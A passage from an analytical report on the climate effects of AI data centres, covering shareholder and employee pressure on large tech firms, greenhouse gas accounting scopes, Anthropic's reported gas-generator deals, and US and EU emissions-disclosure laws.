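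| Amazon, 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | No ten-vote shares |
| Meta, 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 6.9% | At least 17% |
| Meta, 2026 | AI data sourcing | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Data centres and climate goals | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
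| Alphabet, June 2026 | Oversight of AI data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight by the Audit Committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |

All of these proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. Those votes were decisive only on proposals to reduce the founders' own power. A proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31.1% of the vote, but an estimated 95.9% excluding the Class B shares. A similar proposal at Meta won 26.5%, so at least two-thirds of the outside votes supported it. Outside investors want more power over these companies, but most do not want to use it to obtain reports on AI or emissions.

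The extra votes attached to Class B shares can still keep minority shareholders' proposals off the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if support in the latest vote was below 15%, and the official count includes the extra votes. Alphabet could therefore exclude both the climate proposal and the AI data proposal from its 2027 ballot. Without the Class B votes, support for both would have been well above 15%.

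Environmental proposals sometimes win more support than proposals on AI risk. Amazon's vote on data centres and climate goals drew more support than any AI-related proposal at the three companies in 2026. At Alphabet, the climate proposal won more support than those on water use and board oversight, but less than those on misinformation and data. Alphabet's board opposed the climate and water proposals, saying the company already publishes detailed environmental reports. That meets a request for information, but publishing emissions does not reduce them, and none of these proposals asked the company to change its power supply.

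### Repeated attempts to assign responsibility at Alphabet

Since at least 2019, investors have pressed Alphabet's board to assign responsibility for AI's effects on society. That year a group including the fund manager Hermes proposed a Societal Risk Oversight Committee. According to the 2021 survey, the proposal failed partly because the founders did not support it. In 2023 other investors asked for a risk oversight committee, citing doubts that the existing one could handle privacy, content and AI.

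The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' proposal *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) called for clearer oversight of AI. It relied on the argument about diversified investors that failed in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. Shareholders can still vote on that basis, even though directors have no duty to act on it.

The 2026 proposal, by SHARE and two investment firms, asked the board to add the responsible development of AI and its effects on human rights to the Audit Committee's charter. It won less support than the other AI proposals except the one on water. Glass Lewis suggests that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible remedy, and that some may have feared overloading the Audit Committee. That fear seems reasonable, since the committee met thirteen times in 2025.

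This proposal probably did not prompt Alphabet to create its Risk and Compliance Committee, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits it with moving the company because the committee was created before the vote. The proposal's text, on PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, objects to charter changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, so it must have been written after them. The earlier proposals may have had some influence. If so, investors got a committee with nearly the name they had asked for in 2023, but without AI, human rights or sustainability in its charter.

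### Employee campaigns

Employees have sometimes achieved more than shareholders, and in less time. In 2018 someone, probably a Google employee, told the press about Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project to classify drone video. More than 3,000 employees then signed an open letter against it. Google said it would leave the project and published principles for its future work, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Later that year, over 1,000 employees opposed a censored search engine for China, and Google eventually abandoned it.

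According to the survey, employee campaigns could work because people with AI skills were scarce, so managers had reason to fear losing them, and because press coverage made it safer for others to speak. But such campaigns often fail. In 2018, Microsoft employees asked the company to withdraw from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract, and it refused. That same year, hundreds of Amazon employees asked their company to stop selling facial recognition to the police. Amazon did so only in 2020, after nationwide protests against police violence and a similar decision by IBM.

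The climate campaign by Amazon employees is the best environmental test of employee and shareholder pressure. The employees published their letter on oil extraction in April 2019, though the survey dates it to 2018. They wanted Amazon to adopt a company-wide climate plan and stop selling specialised cloud and AI services that help oil companies find and extract more oil. Employees who owned shares also proposed a climate plan at the annual meeting that May, and about 30% of the votes supported it. In September, the day before more than a thousand employees were due to walk out, Amazon promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040, but it kept its oil customers.

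The survey correctly records the oil campaign as a failure, but the employees probably helped to win the climate pledge. Amazon made a distant promise about its own emissions but would not give up current sales. The campaign also carried personal risks. Amazon dismissed two of the campaign's leaders in 2020, and in 2021 it settled a complaint that the dismissals were illegal.

Employee pressure has had mixed results since 2025. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, its employees' best-known victory, after less than seven years. Microsoft employees protested for more than a year against the Israeli military's use of the company's technology, and Microsoft dismissed several of them. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The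 protests had kept attention on the issue, but the newspaper's evidence prompted the company's review.

Shareholders took up the same cause. Two proposals on human rights each won more than a quarter of the votes at Microsoft that December, far more than any other outside proposal, GeekWire reported. One of them will be on the ballot again at the meeting on December 8, 2026. Its backers now hold more than $300 million of shares, almost four times as much as in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

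In 2025, former OpenAI employees ran an unusually successful campaign on AI safety, calling for the nonprofit to keep control of the company. They took their complaint to the attorneys general, who have legal power over the company, so it carried more weight than an internal petition would have.

Employees have had less success on AI's energy use. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter warning that the company was developing AI too fast and at the expense of its climate goals. They asked it to run its data centres on clean energy. Amazon defended its climate record and did not agree to their demands.

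A dispute over turbines also gives AI staff less leverage than Project Maven did. Google needed its engineers to build the Pentagon's software, so their refusal directly threatened the project. Outside contractors can install and run gas turbines, so researchers who object can only threaten to leave their other work. They would have to care enough about the pollution to risk their jobs and shares, and they may not live near the plant.

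## How the emissions of AI computing are counted and what developers publish

Shareholders and employees who object to a data centre's effect on the climate rely on companies' published emissions figures. Under the usual accounting rules, the same data centre can add either 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or nothing to a developer's headline total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta publish totals every year, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published almost nothing about their emissions, even as Anthropic prepares to run some of its data centres on gas.

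### Scopes and operational control

Most large companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, standards from two nonprofits, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources a company owns or controls, such as a boiler, a delivery van or a gas turbine. Scope 2 covers generating the energy the company buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products, in 15 categories. For an AI developer, Scope 3 includes emissions from making chips, from the concrete in new buildings and, usually, from rented computing.

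Before sorting anything, a company has to decide which operations count as its own. Many use the "operational control" test, which asks whether the company has full authority to set and carry out operating policies at the site. If it does, it counts all of the site's direct emissions, even if it owns only 40% of the site. If a partner runs the site, the company counts none of them in Scope 1. (The Protocol also lets companies divide emissions by ownership share, or use a test of financial control.)

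The test is easy to apply to a power plant with one operator, but harder to apply to a data centre where the tenant chooses the chips and what they run, while the landlord manages the cooling and the electricity supply. Two companies with similar leases could reasonably reach different answers.

The Protocol requires companies to calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions rate of the power the company has contracted to buy. Under this method, a company can buy renewable energy certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and count that much of its electricity as zero-emission.

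### One data centre, four sets of accounts

Suppose a data centre can draw one gigawatt and runs at 80% of that on average. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, it uses about 7.0 million megawatt-hours. Generating that electricity emits about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which an efficient gas plant can achieve. This example assumes that the local grid emits at the same rate.

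| How the developer gets its power | Where the emissions appear | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It runs its own gas plant | Scope 1 | 2.8 million tonnes |
| (b) It buys grid power | Scope 2 | About 2.8 million tonnes by either method |
| (c) It buys grid power and matching certificates | Scope 2 | 2.8 million tonnes location-based, zero market-based |
| (d) It rents the computing from a cloud company | Normally Scope 3 | Anything from 2.8 million tonnes to almost zero, depending on the cloud company's method and contracts |

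A developer that generates power at its own plant cannot use certificates to reduce the emissions it reports for that plant, because certificates apply only to Scope 2. It must report every tonne the plant emits under Scope 1 and list any carbon removal it pays for separately. The Scope 1 figure still leaves out methane that leaks from the wells and pipelines supplying the plant, because those leaks belong in Scope 3.

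In case (d), the cloud company also reports the emissions in its own Scope 1 or 2. The Protocol allows this overlap by design because both companies can influence the emissions, but adding up different companies' totals therefore counts some tonnes twice. If the cloud company has bought certificates and gives its customers market-based figures, the developer's share can also fall almost to zero.

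Under these rules, grid power with cheap certificates looks far better than on-site turbines to a board that wants to report low emissions, even where the grid burns mostly gas. The board could also keep the turbines and pay a contractor to run them and sell the company the electricity, which would move the emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 2. Neither change would necessarily reduce actual emissions. The scopes also exclude nitrogen oxides, so a company could report its greenhouse gases accurately and still omit the pollution that most directly harms the plant's neighbours.

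### What certificates change

The developer needs about 7.0 million certificates to bring its market-based figure to zero in case (c). At an illustrative price of $3 each, they would cost $21 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of the data centre. The developer can reach zero by buying certificates from a hydroelectric dam that has run for decades, which probably doesn't change how much anyone emits. It can also reach zero by signing a 15-year contract that allows someone to finance a new wind farm, which may cut emissions substantially.

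In a 2022 study, Anders Bjørn and colleagues measured how much renewable energy certificates affected the reported emissions of 115 companies with climate targets. Together the companies had reported a 31% fall in Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10%.

Another weakness is that companies match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so a solar farm's midday output can cover a data centre's use at midnight. In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that companies should match each hour's use with clean power generated in that hour, on a grid that could deliver it. A data centre that bought only solar power would then have to report emissions for its electricity use at night. Amazon and Meta have supported a different approach, which would credit companies for the emissions their purchases avoid on any grid. A solar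 farm does avoid more emissions on a coal-heavy grid than on a clean one. But nobody can observe how much a grid would have emitted without the solar farm, so the credit would depend on an estimate that the company has an interest in making large.

### What the largest companies report

The four largest builders of data centres publish annual environmental reports. The table compares their totals with their own goals. The figures are for 2024, except Meta's, which is for 2023, so they predate the construction boom of 2026.

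| Company | Goal | Reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve its 2019 emissions by 2030 and neutralise the rest | 11.5 million tonnes, 51% above 2019 |
| Microsoft | Remove more carbon than it emits by 2030 | 23% above 2020 |
| Amazon | Net zero by 2040 | 68 million tonnes, about a third above 2019 |
| Meta | Net zero, including its supply chain, by 2030 | About 7.4 million tonnes |

All the totals use market-based accounting, and Google's excludes some Scope 3 purchases that the company considers peripheral to its business. Meta's figures depend heavily on the method. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that Meta's Scope 2 emissions for 2022 were 273 tonnes under market-based accounting and more than 3.8 million tonnes under location-based accounting. Meta disclosed both figures, but a reader who saw only the smaller one would have learned almost nothing about its data centres.

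The totals show that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were moving away from their goals before the largest AI data centres opened. They do not show how much of the growth in emissions comes from AI, because Amazon's total also includes warehouses and delivery vans, and Google's includes everything from search to office buildings. *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) found that all four companies still had net-zero goals in August 2026, although their emissions were rising sharply.

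On-site gas will make those goals harder to meet in companies' reported emissions, because certificates cannot cancel Scope 1 emissions. According to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed contracts for more than five gigawatts of on-site generating capacity of various kinds in 2026. Google, which had long been the most reluctant of these companies to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts of gas turbines at a single campus with no grid connection. At the load and emissions rate in the worked example, those turbines would emit about 2.6 million tonnes a year, more than a fifth of Google's 2024 total. If Google runs the turbines itself, it will have to report all of those emissions as Scope 1.

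### Figures per query and per model

Some developers have published figures for a single use of a chatbot. Google, which published its figures in August 2025, gave the most detailed method. It calculated that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. It included the energy for idle machines and cooling, which simpler estimates often omit. It left out images and video, model training, users' devices and the networks that carry the data. Because the figures are medians, they also give little information about the longest and most demanding requests.

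Google's emissions figure is market-based. At 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours would cause about 0.10 grams, roughly three times the published number.

OpenAI has published much less. In a June 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.3 millilitres of water. He did not explain what counted as an average query or how the company had calculated these figures, and he gave no figure for emissions.

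In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study of one model, Mistral Large 2, that also included training. Mistral estimated that training the model and running it for 18 months caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. It put a one-page answer at 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water. Mistral excluded users' devices and did not publish how much electricity the model used, so outsiders can't recalculate the emissions for a different grid. Its emissions figure per answer is 38 times Google's, but the two figures aren't comparable because the companies measured different tasks with different methods.

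Even an accurate figure per query is a poor guide to a company's total electricity use. In July 2025, ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 0.31 terawatt-hours a year, under 5% of what the one-gigawatt data centre in the worked example uses. OpenAI and its partners are building several sites of around that size, so most of the electricity must go to other work, such as training, generating video and running agents that may work for hours on one task.

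A dashboard from the Sustainable AI Group, founded by people who used to work in the industry, estimates how energy-intensive different companies' models are relative to one another, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Such comparisons could help customers choose between models, but nobody can check them properly without the developers' own measurements.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish

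Raimonde and Maxwell found that, as of August 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, set a net-zero target or published a sustainability report. The emissions of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were also unknown. The public knows more about xAI's turbines around Memphis than about its other sources of emissions, because air-pollution permits are public.

Raimonde and Maxwell attribute this silence partly to investors, many of whom have stopped pressing companies on climate, and partly to the retreat of American regulators. They contrast the AI developers with ExxonMobil, which has voluntarily published sustainability reports for years. California's disclosure law was due to begin requiring large companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in November 2026. Emissions from rented computing normally fall in Scope 3, so those reports could leave out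 most of the emissions these developers have caused so far.

Without company data, estimates for the whole industry vary with what they include. Raimonde and Maxwell cite the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, which calculated that new gas plants for American data centres could soon emit as much as Australia. Ketan Joshi, a climate writer and harsh critic of AI companies, estimates in *BRIEFING* (2026) that the AI boom may already cause more emissions over its whole life cycle than international aviation. Both estimates are warnings about where construction is heading, and neither shows any one developer's share of the total.

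### Anthropic's move from rented computing to gas

Worland (2026) reports in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO* that, until recently, Anthropic relied largely on data centres built by other companies, including Amazon and Google. This was case (d) in the worked example. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to use Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis. Joshi (2026) condemned the deal in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* because the site runs on fossil fuels. If SpaceX operates the turbines there, their emissions belong in SpaceX's Scope 1 and Anthropic's share in Anthropic's Scope 3. Anthropic's choice of supplier contributes to the pollution, but its board did not have to approve the turbines.

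The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering describes a strategy called "Anthropic Direct", under which the company leases chips itself and places them in data centres dedicated to its use. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, explains that data centres take longer to arrange than chips but cost less, so the company can reserve the buildings early and commit to the chips later. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that the plans include a $50 billion investment in Texas and New York.

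Some of the new sites will have their own gas-fired power plants. The prospectus discusses them in a risk section headed "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints", according to *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) in Marcellus Drilling News, a gas industry trade publication. The section treats gas as something Anthropic might fail to get. The company expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity in places that allow on-site generation, and warns that generators, turbines and transformers can take years to obtain. An amended filing on November 2 disclosed a further financial risk, that Anthropic bears the cost of fuel at some of the planned sites, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports.

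Anthropic's prospectus mentions clean energy only briefly. According to Latitude Media, the company warns that it may be unable to get enough solar, wind, battery, nuclear or geothermal power in time, or may have to pay more for it. The concern is reasonable, since connecting to the grid can take years and even Google, which bought a power developer in 2025, is now installing gas turbines. But the same prospectus also describes volatile fuel prices and scarce pipelines, which are business reasons to avoid gas. Poor reliability is another. Latitude Media lists cracked turbines at sites in Britain and Memphis, and a power failure at an on-site gas plant in Virginia that forced a data centre to run on diesel generators for almost a day.

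In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had agreed in late September to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, a Texas supplier, for about $3.4 billion. Hong describes the deal as the largest direct investment in generating equipment by an AI company and says the generators are due within two years. The public evidence for the deal is incomplete. EconoTimes points out that OnePWR's financial adviser lists a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed AI laboratory but does not give the capacity, and that the prospectus does not connect its fuel terms to OnePWR. SemiAnalysis reports a further deal for 300 to 500 megawatts with another supplier, Enchanted Rock.

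If all 1.7 gigawatts ran at 80% load and emitted 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would produce about 4.8 million tonnes a year, roughly two-fifths of the total Google reported for 2024. The real figure could be lower, since operators often keep spare generators in case others fail, or higher if the generators are less efficient than assumed here.

How Anthropic reports these emissions will depend on who has authority over the generators' operation, regardless of who pays for the fuel. If Anthropic has operational control, they will be the first large Scope 1 emissions in its accounts. If a contractor runs the plant and sells it electricity, they will fall in Scope 2, and if a landlord controls the whole site, they may fall in Scope 3.

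### Anthropic's commitments and its critics

Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR immediately replied when Hong asked about the deal. Anthropic made its fullest public commitment on energy on February 11, 2026, when it promised to protect consumers from higher electricity prices caused by its data centres. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect them, cut their power use when demand peaks, and "work to bring net-new power generation online" to match their needs. Until that generation exists, it has promised to estimate and cover any effect on prices. These promises apply to data centres that partners develop for Anthropic's workloads. For existing sites where it leases capacity, Anthropic has promised only to explore what more it can do.

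The pledge responds to a real complaint, and SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that political pressure and similar promises by OpenAI and Microsoft prompted it. But it concerns electricity bills rather than emissions. It does not require the new generation to be clean, so a gas plant would satisfy it. It makes a general promise to address local environmental effects, and its only specific example is water-efficient cooling. Anthropic's policy proposals are also neutral between fuels. In a paper on building AI infrastructure in the United States, Anthropic asked the government to speed up permits for natural gas as well as geothermal and nuclear power, partly by reducing overlapping environmental reviews.

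Anthropic's clearest step on climate came in June 2026, when it joined Frontier, a group of companies that pay to remove carbon dioxide from the air. *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the group announced $915 million in new commitments at the same time. The money may help an immature technology develop, but it is small compared with the cost of removing the emissions. At an illustrative $300 a tonne, removing 4.8 million tonnes a year would cost about $1.4 billion annually.

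Critics used Anthropic's share offering to draw attention to what the company had not said. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about risks to anyone other than investors. This is partly a complaint about prospectuses in general, which exist to warn investors. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, makes a criticism more specific to Anthropic, that it presents itself as the responsible AI company but seldom discusses its contribution to climate change. Anthropic chose the goals in its public benefit report, and no law stopped it from including emissions.

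Climate Power, a campaign group that favours clean energy, said in *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) that its tracker showed Anthropic had a larger "air pollution footprint" than xAI and SpaceX. The claim concerns air pollution from data centres, not greenhouse gas emissions. The announcement gives no tonnages and doesn't explain how the group divides pollution between a company that runs a data centre and one that rents it. Climate Power also says Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. If the tracker attributes a data centre's pollution to the company renting it, some of Anthropic's footprint may come from Musk's own turbines.

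The ranking may also include plants that are not yet running. The announcement cites the $3.4 billion deal as a reason for calling Anthropic one of the worst polluters, but the generators may not be available until 2028. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic pollutes more than xAI today, although the gas deal is much better evidence of how Anthropic's emissions will change.

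## Laws that require environmental disclosure

Since November 2026, California has required the largest companies doing business there, including AI developers, to report emissions from sources they own and from the energy they buy. A federal appeals court has blocked the part of the law that would have covered rented computing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing. No US federal rule requires companies to report their company-wide emissions. The European Union collects more information, including the energy use of individual AI models, but keeps much of it from the public.

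### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 in October 2023. SB 253 covers greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 covers the financial risks that climate change poses to a company.

SB 253 applies to businesses formed under American law that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and do business in California, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act*. They need not be listed on a stock exchange. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the appeals court estimated the law covers about 1,971 companies. A covered company must count its emissions wherever they occur, so its California report must include emissions from its gas plant in Texas or Tennessee. The French developer Mistral would have to report only if it had an American business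 of that size.

Companies must report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026, following the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The law also called for Scope 3 emissions from 2027. Reports go to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, or to a nonprofit it hires, and must appear on a public website within 90 days. An independent firm must check the figures. Until 2030 the firm only has to give "limited assurance", meaning it has found no sign of a serious error. After that it must give "reasonable assurance", which is closer to a financial audit.

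The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year, about 2% of the cost of buying certificates for the one-gigawatt data centre in the earlier worked example. Even so, directors may not choose to skip the report and pay the fine.

CARB's detailed regulation took effect on October 12, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), less than a month before the first reports were due on November 10. Because the rules came so late, companies may submit for the first year whatever data they already had or were collecting on December 5, 2024, with no outside check. CARB asks companies that were collecting no data on that date to send a letter saying so, according to its *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026).

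Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that, in August 2026, Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its footprint and comply with the law, and that OpenAI was coordinating with its data-centre partners. Some of the first reports may contain no emissions figures. If either company started measuring its emissions after December 2024, it could have submitted a letter instead.

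Anthropic may not have had to provide even that. The July 2026 draft of the regulation, CARB's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), compares the threshold with the lower of a company's revenues in its two previous fiscal years. Anthropic has said that its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so its 2024 revenue was presumably below the threshold. SpaceX is large enough to meet the threshold, but it bought xAI only in February 2026, so the Memphis turbines will probably first appear in a report due in 2027.

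SB 261 has a lower threshold of $500 million in revenue, which about 2,675 companies meet. It would require each to publish a report every two years on its climate-related financial risks and what it is doing about them. The penalty is $2,500 a day for each violation, up to $50,000, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*. The appeals court suspended SB 261 in November 2025, before the first reports were due.

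### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian business groups challenged both laws. They argued mainly that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. A trial judge refused to block either law while the case continued. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit partly reversed that decision on November 9, 2026, the day before the first reports were due (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*).

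The result depended on the kind of speech each rule compels. If a rule regulates commercial speech, courts apply "intermediate scrutiny", under which the rule must directly advance a substantial public interest. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to most other compelled speech, and few rules pass it. The state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

The majority classed Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to people deciding whether to invest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the reports "function like product warnings in capital markets". A company doesn't have to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's climate policy. The court found that the reports served substantial interests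 in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by 7% to 8% under similar rules.

California also argued that the law would prevent misleading environmental claims. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court rejected this argument because the state had not shown that companies routinely mislead people when discussing climate change.

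Because Scope 3 emissions arise from other people's conduct, the court held that reporting them was not commercial speech and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. The court thought neither would be accurate enough to justify a mandate when the state could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. It also thought Scope 3 emissions were too remotely connected to investors' decisions, and found no evidence that reporting them reduces emissions.

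SB 261 probably failed as well. It requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to explain how climate change should influence their strategy. The majority saw these as opinions on a politically contested subject rather than facts about a transaction.

The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges partly dissented. The trial court must still decide the merits and whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without Scope 3. WilmerHale calls the second question the most consequential one still open, since the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could be struck down too. That seems unlikely, because SB 253 expressly provides that its parts are severable, and companies can report Scopes 1 and 2 without reporting Scope 3.

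### How rented computing drops out

The table covers the data centre discussed earlier, whose electricity causes 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. The entries are based on the assumption that the developer itself is large enough for SB 253 to apply and buys no certificates.

| How the developer gets its computing | What it must report in California | Who else must report the emissions |
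|---|---|---|
| It runs its own gas plant | 2.8 million tonnes (Scope 1) | Nobody |
| It buys electricity from a contractor's gas plant | 2.8 million tonnes (Scope 2) | The contractor, if it is large enough |
| It rents computing from a large cloud company | Normally nothing | The cloud company, as part of its total |
| It rents computing from a company with revenue under $1 billion | Normally nothing | The power supplier, if it is large enough |

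When an AI developer rents computing power, the cloud company usually still reports at least some of the emissions. But it reports one figure for its whole business, so nobody can tell which customer's models caused the emissions. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) notes that the ruling could make AI's full carbon footprint harder to track.

It also makes comparisons between developers misleading. If Anthropic controls the gas generators it has reportedly ordered, the emissions it reports will rise by millions of tonnes when they start running. A rival that rents the same amount of computing from someone else's gas-powered data centre could report almost nothing. The rules make a developer's decision to own generators unusually visible, which is useful, but they also give a board that dislikes the publicity a reason to let a landlord own them instead.

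The court's reasoning applies poorly to rented computing. It described Scope 3 as "diffuse third-party conduct", which fairly describes thousands of suppliers' factories and employees' commutes. But an AI developer rents from a handful of companies under very large contracts, and its own software determines the load on the chips. Those companies can measure the electricity it uses. Investors also have good reason to care, because computing is a developer's largest expense and fuel prices affect its cost. A narrower law that covered only rented computing might therefore survive, although no court has considered one. Morrison Foerster expects that California's legislature may try again in 2027.

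### Federal securities law

The SEC adopted a national climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It would have required listed companies to describe their material climate risks and how their boards oversee those risks. Larger companies would also have had to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions, if those were material to investors, and have the figures checked. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court. That September, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence, and the rule has never taken effect.

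General securities law still requires a listed company to tell investors about the main risks of buying its shares and the material effects of complying with environmental regulation. The company must also disclose certain pollution cases brought by governments if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a higher threshold the company sets, up to $1 million. That rule does not cover private lawsuits, such as the NAACP's over the turbines in Southaven, so a listed company would have to disclose such a suit only if it was material.

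In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. This explains why Anthropic's prospectus discusses gas shortages and fuel costs at length. Investors need to know whether the company can get power and at what price, but securities law doesn't automatically entitle them to know how much carbon dioxide the power plant will emit.

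Liability is strictest for a public offering. People who buy the new shares can sue the company over a materially misleading registration statement without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The directors are also liable unless they show that they reasonably believed, after a reasonable investigation, that the statement was true. Anthropic's directors therefore had a personal reason to check the statements about turbines and fuel in the company's November 2026 prospectus.

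In an ordinary fraud suit, which can cover statements made at any time, investors must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence is not enough unless it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that promises clean power and then burns gas therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that has never mentioned its emissions.

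In 2022 the SEC accused Vale, a Brazilian mining company, of deceiving investors about the safety of its dams before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future cost of carbon, but lost at trial in 2019 because the state had not shown that any reasonable investor was misled. Vale's investors had lost billions of dollars when its dam failed, whereas the harm from a company's carbon emissions rarely affects its share price.

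California also passed AB 1305 in 2023, which requires companies that claim in the state to be "carbon neutral" or to have reached net zero to publish the evidence on their websites. The fine is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $500,000. The public can use this evidence to test such claims, but a developer that makes none doesn't have to publish anything under the law.

### The EPA's facility reports

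The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected greenhouse gas emissions data from individual sites since 2010. In general, a site must report each year if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The EPA checks the data electronically, publishes it, and can seek daily penalties under the Clean Air Act. A gas plant that emits 0.40 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour would reach the threshold at an average output of about seven megawatts, and one that powered a gigawatt data centre at the same rate would exceed it more than a hundredfold.

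These reports are more useful to a plant's neighbours than a company-wide total, because they identify the site. But a data centre that burns no fuel itself reports nothing for the grid electricity it uses. The programme also exempts portable equipment and emergency generators, and xAI's dispute with regulators began with turbines that local officials treated as temporary.

In September 2025, the EPA proposed to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for almost every type of source, arguing that it was costly and that the Clean Air Act did not require it. Under the proposal, on-site gas plants at data centres would no longer have to report their emissions. Air-pollution permits would remain public, but they mainly show how much a plant is allowed to emit rather than its actual emissions. California would require only large companies to report these emissions, and would not require them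 to list emissions by site.

### European rules for companies, data centres and models

Three European laws collect different parts of the information.

| Law | Who must report | What they report | Who can see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover; non-EU groups with over €450 million in EU turnover and a subsidiary or branch there with over €200 million | Emissions, pollution, water use and other effects on people and the environment | The public | Set by each country |
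| Energy Efficiency Directive | Owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Energy and water use, waste heat, share of renewable energy | Regulators; the public sees combined totals | Set by each country |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | The model's known or estimated energy use | The EU's AI Office and national regulators, on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

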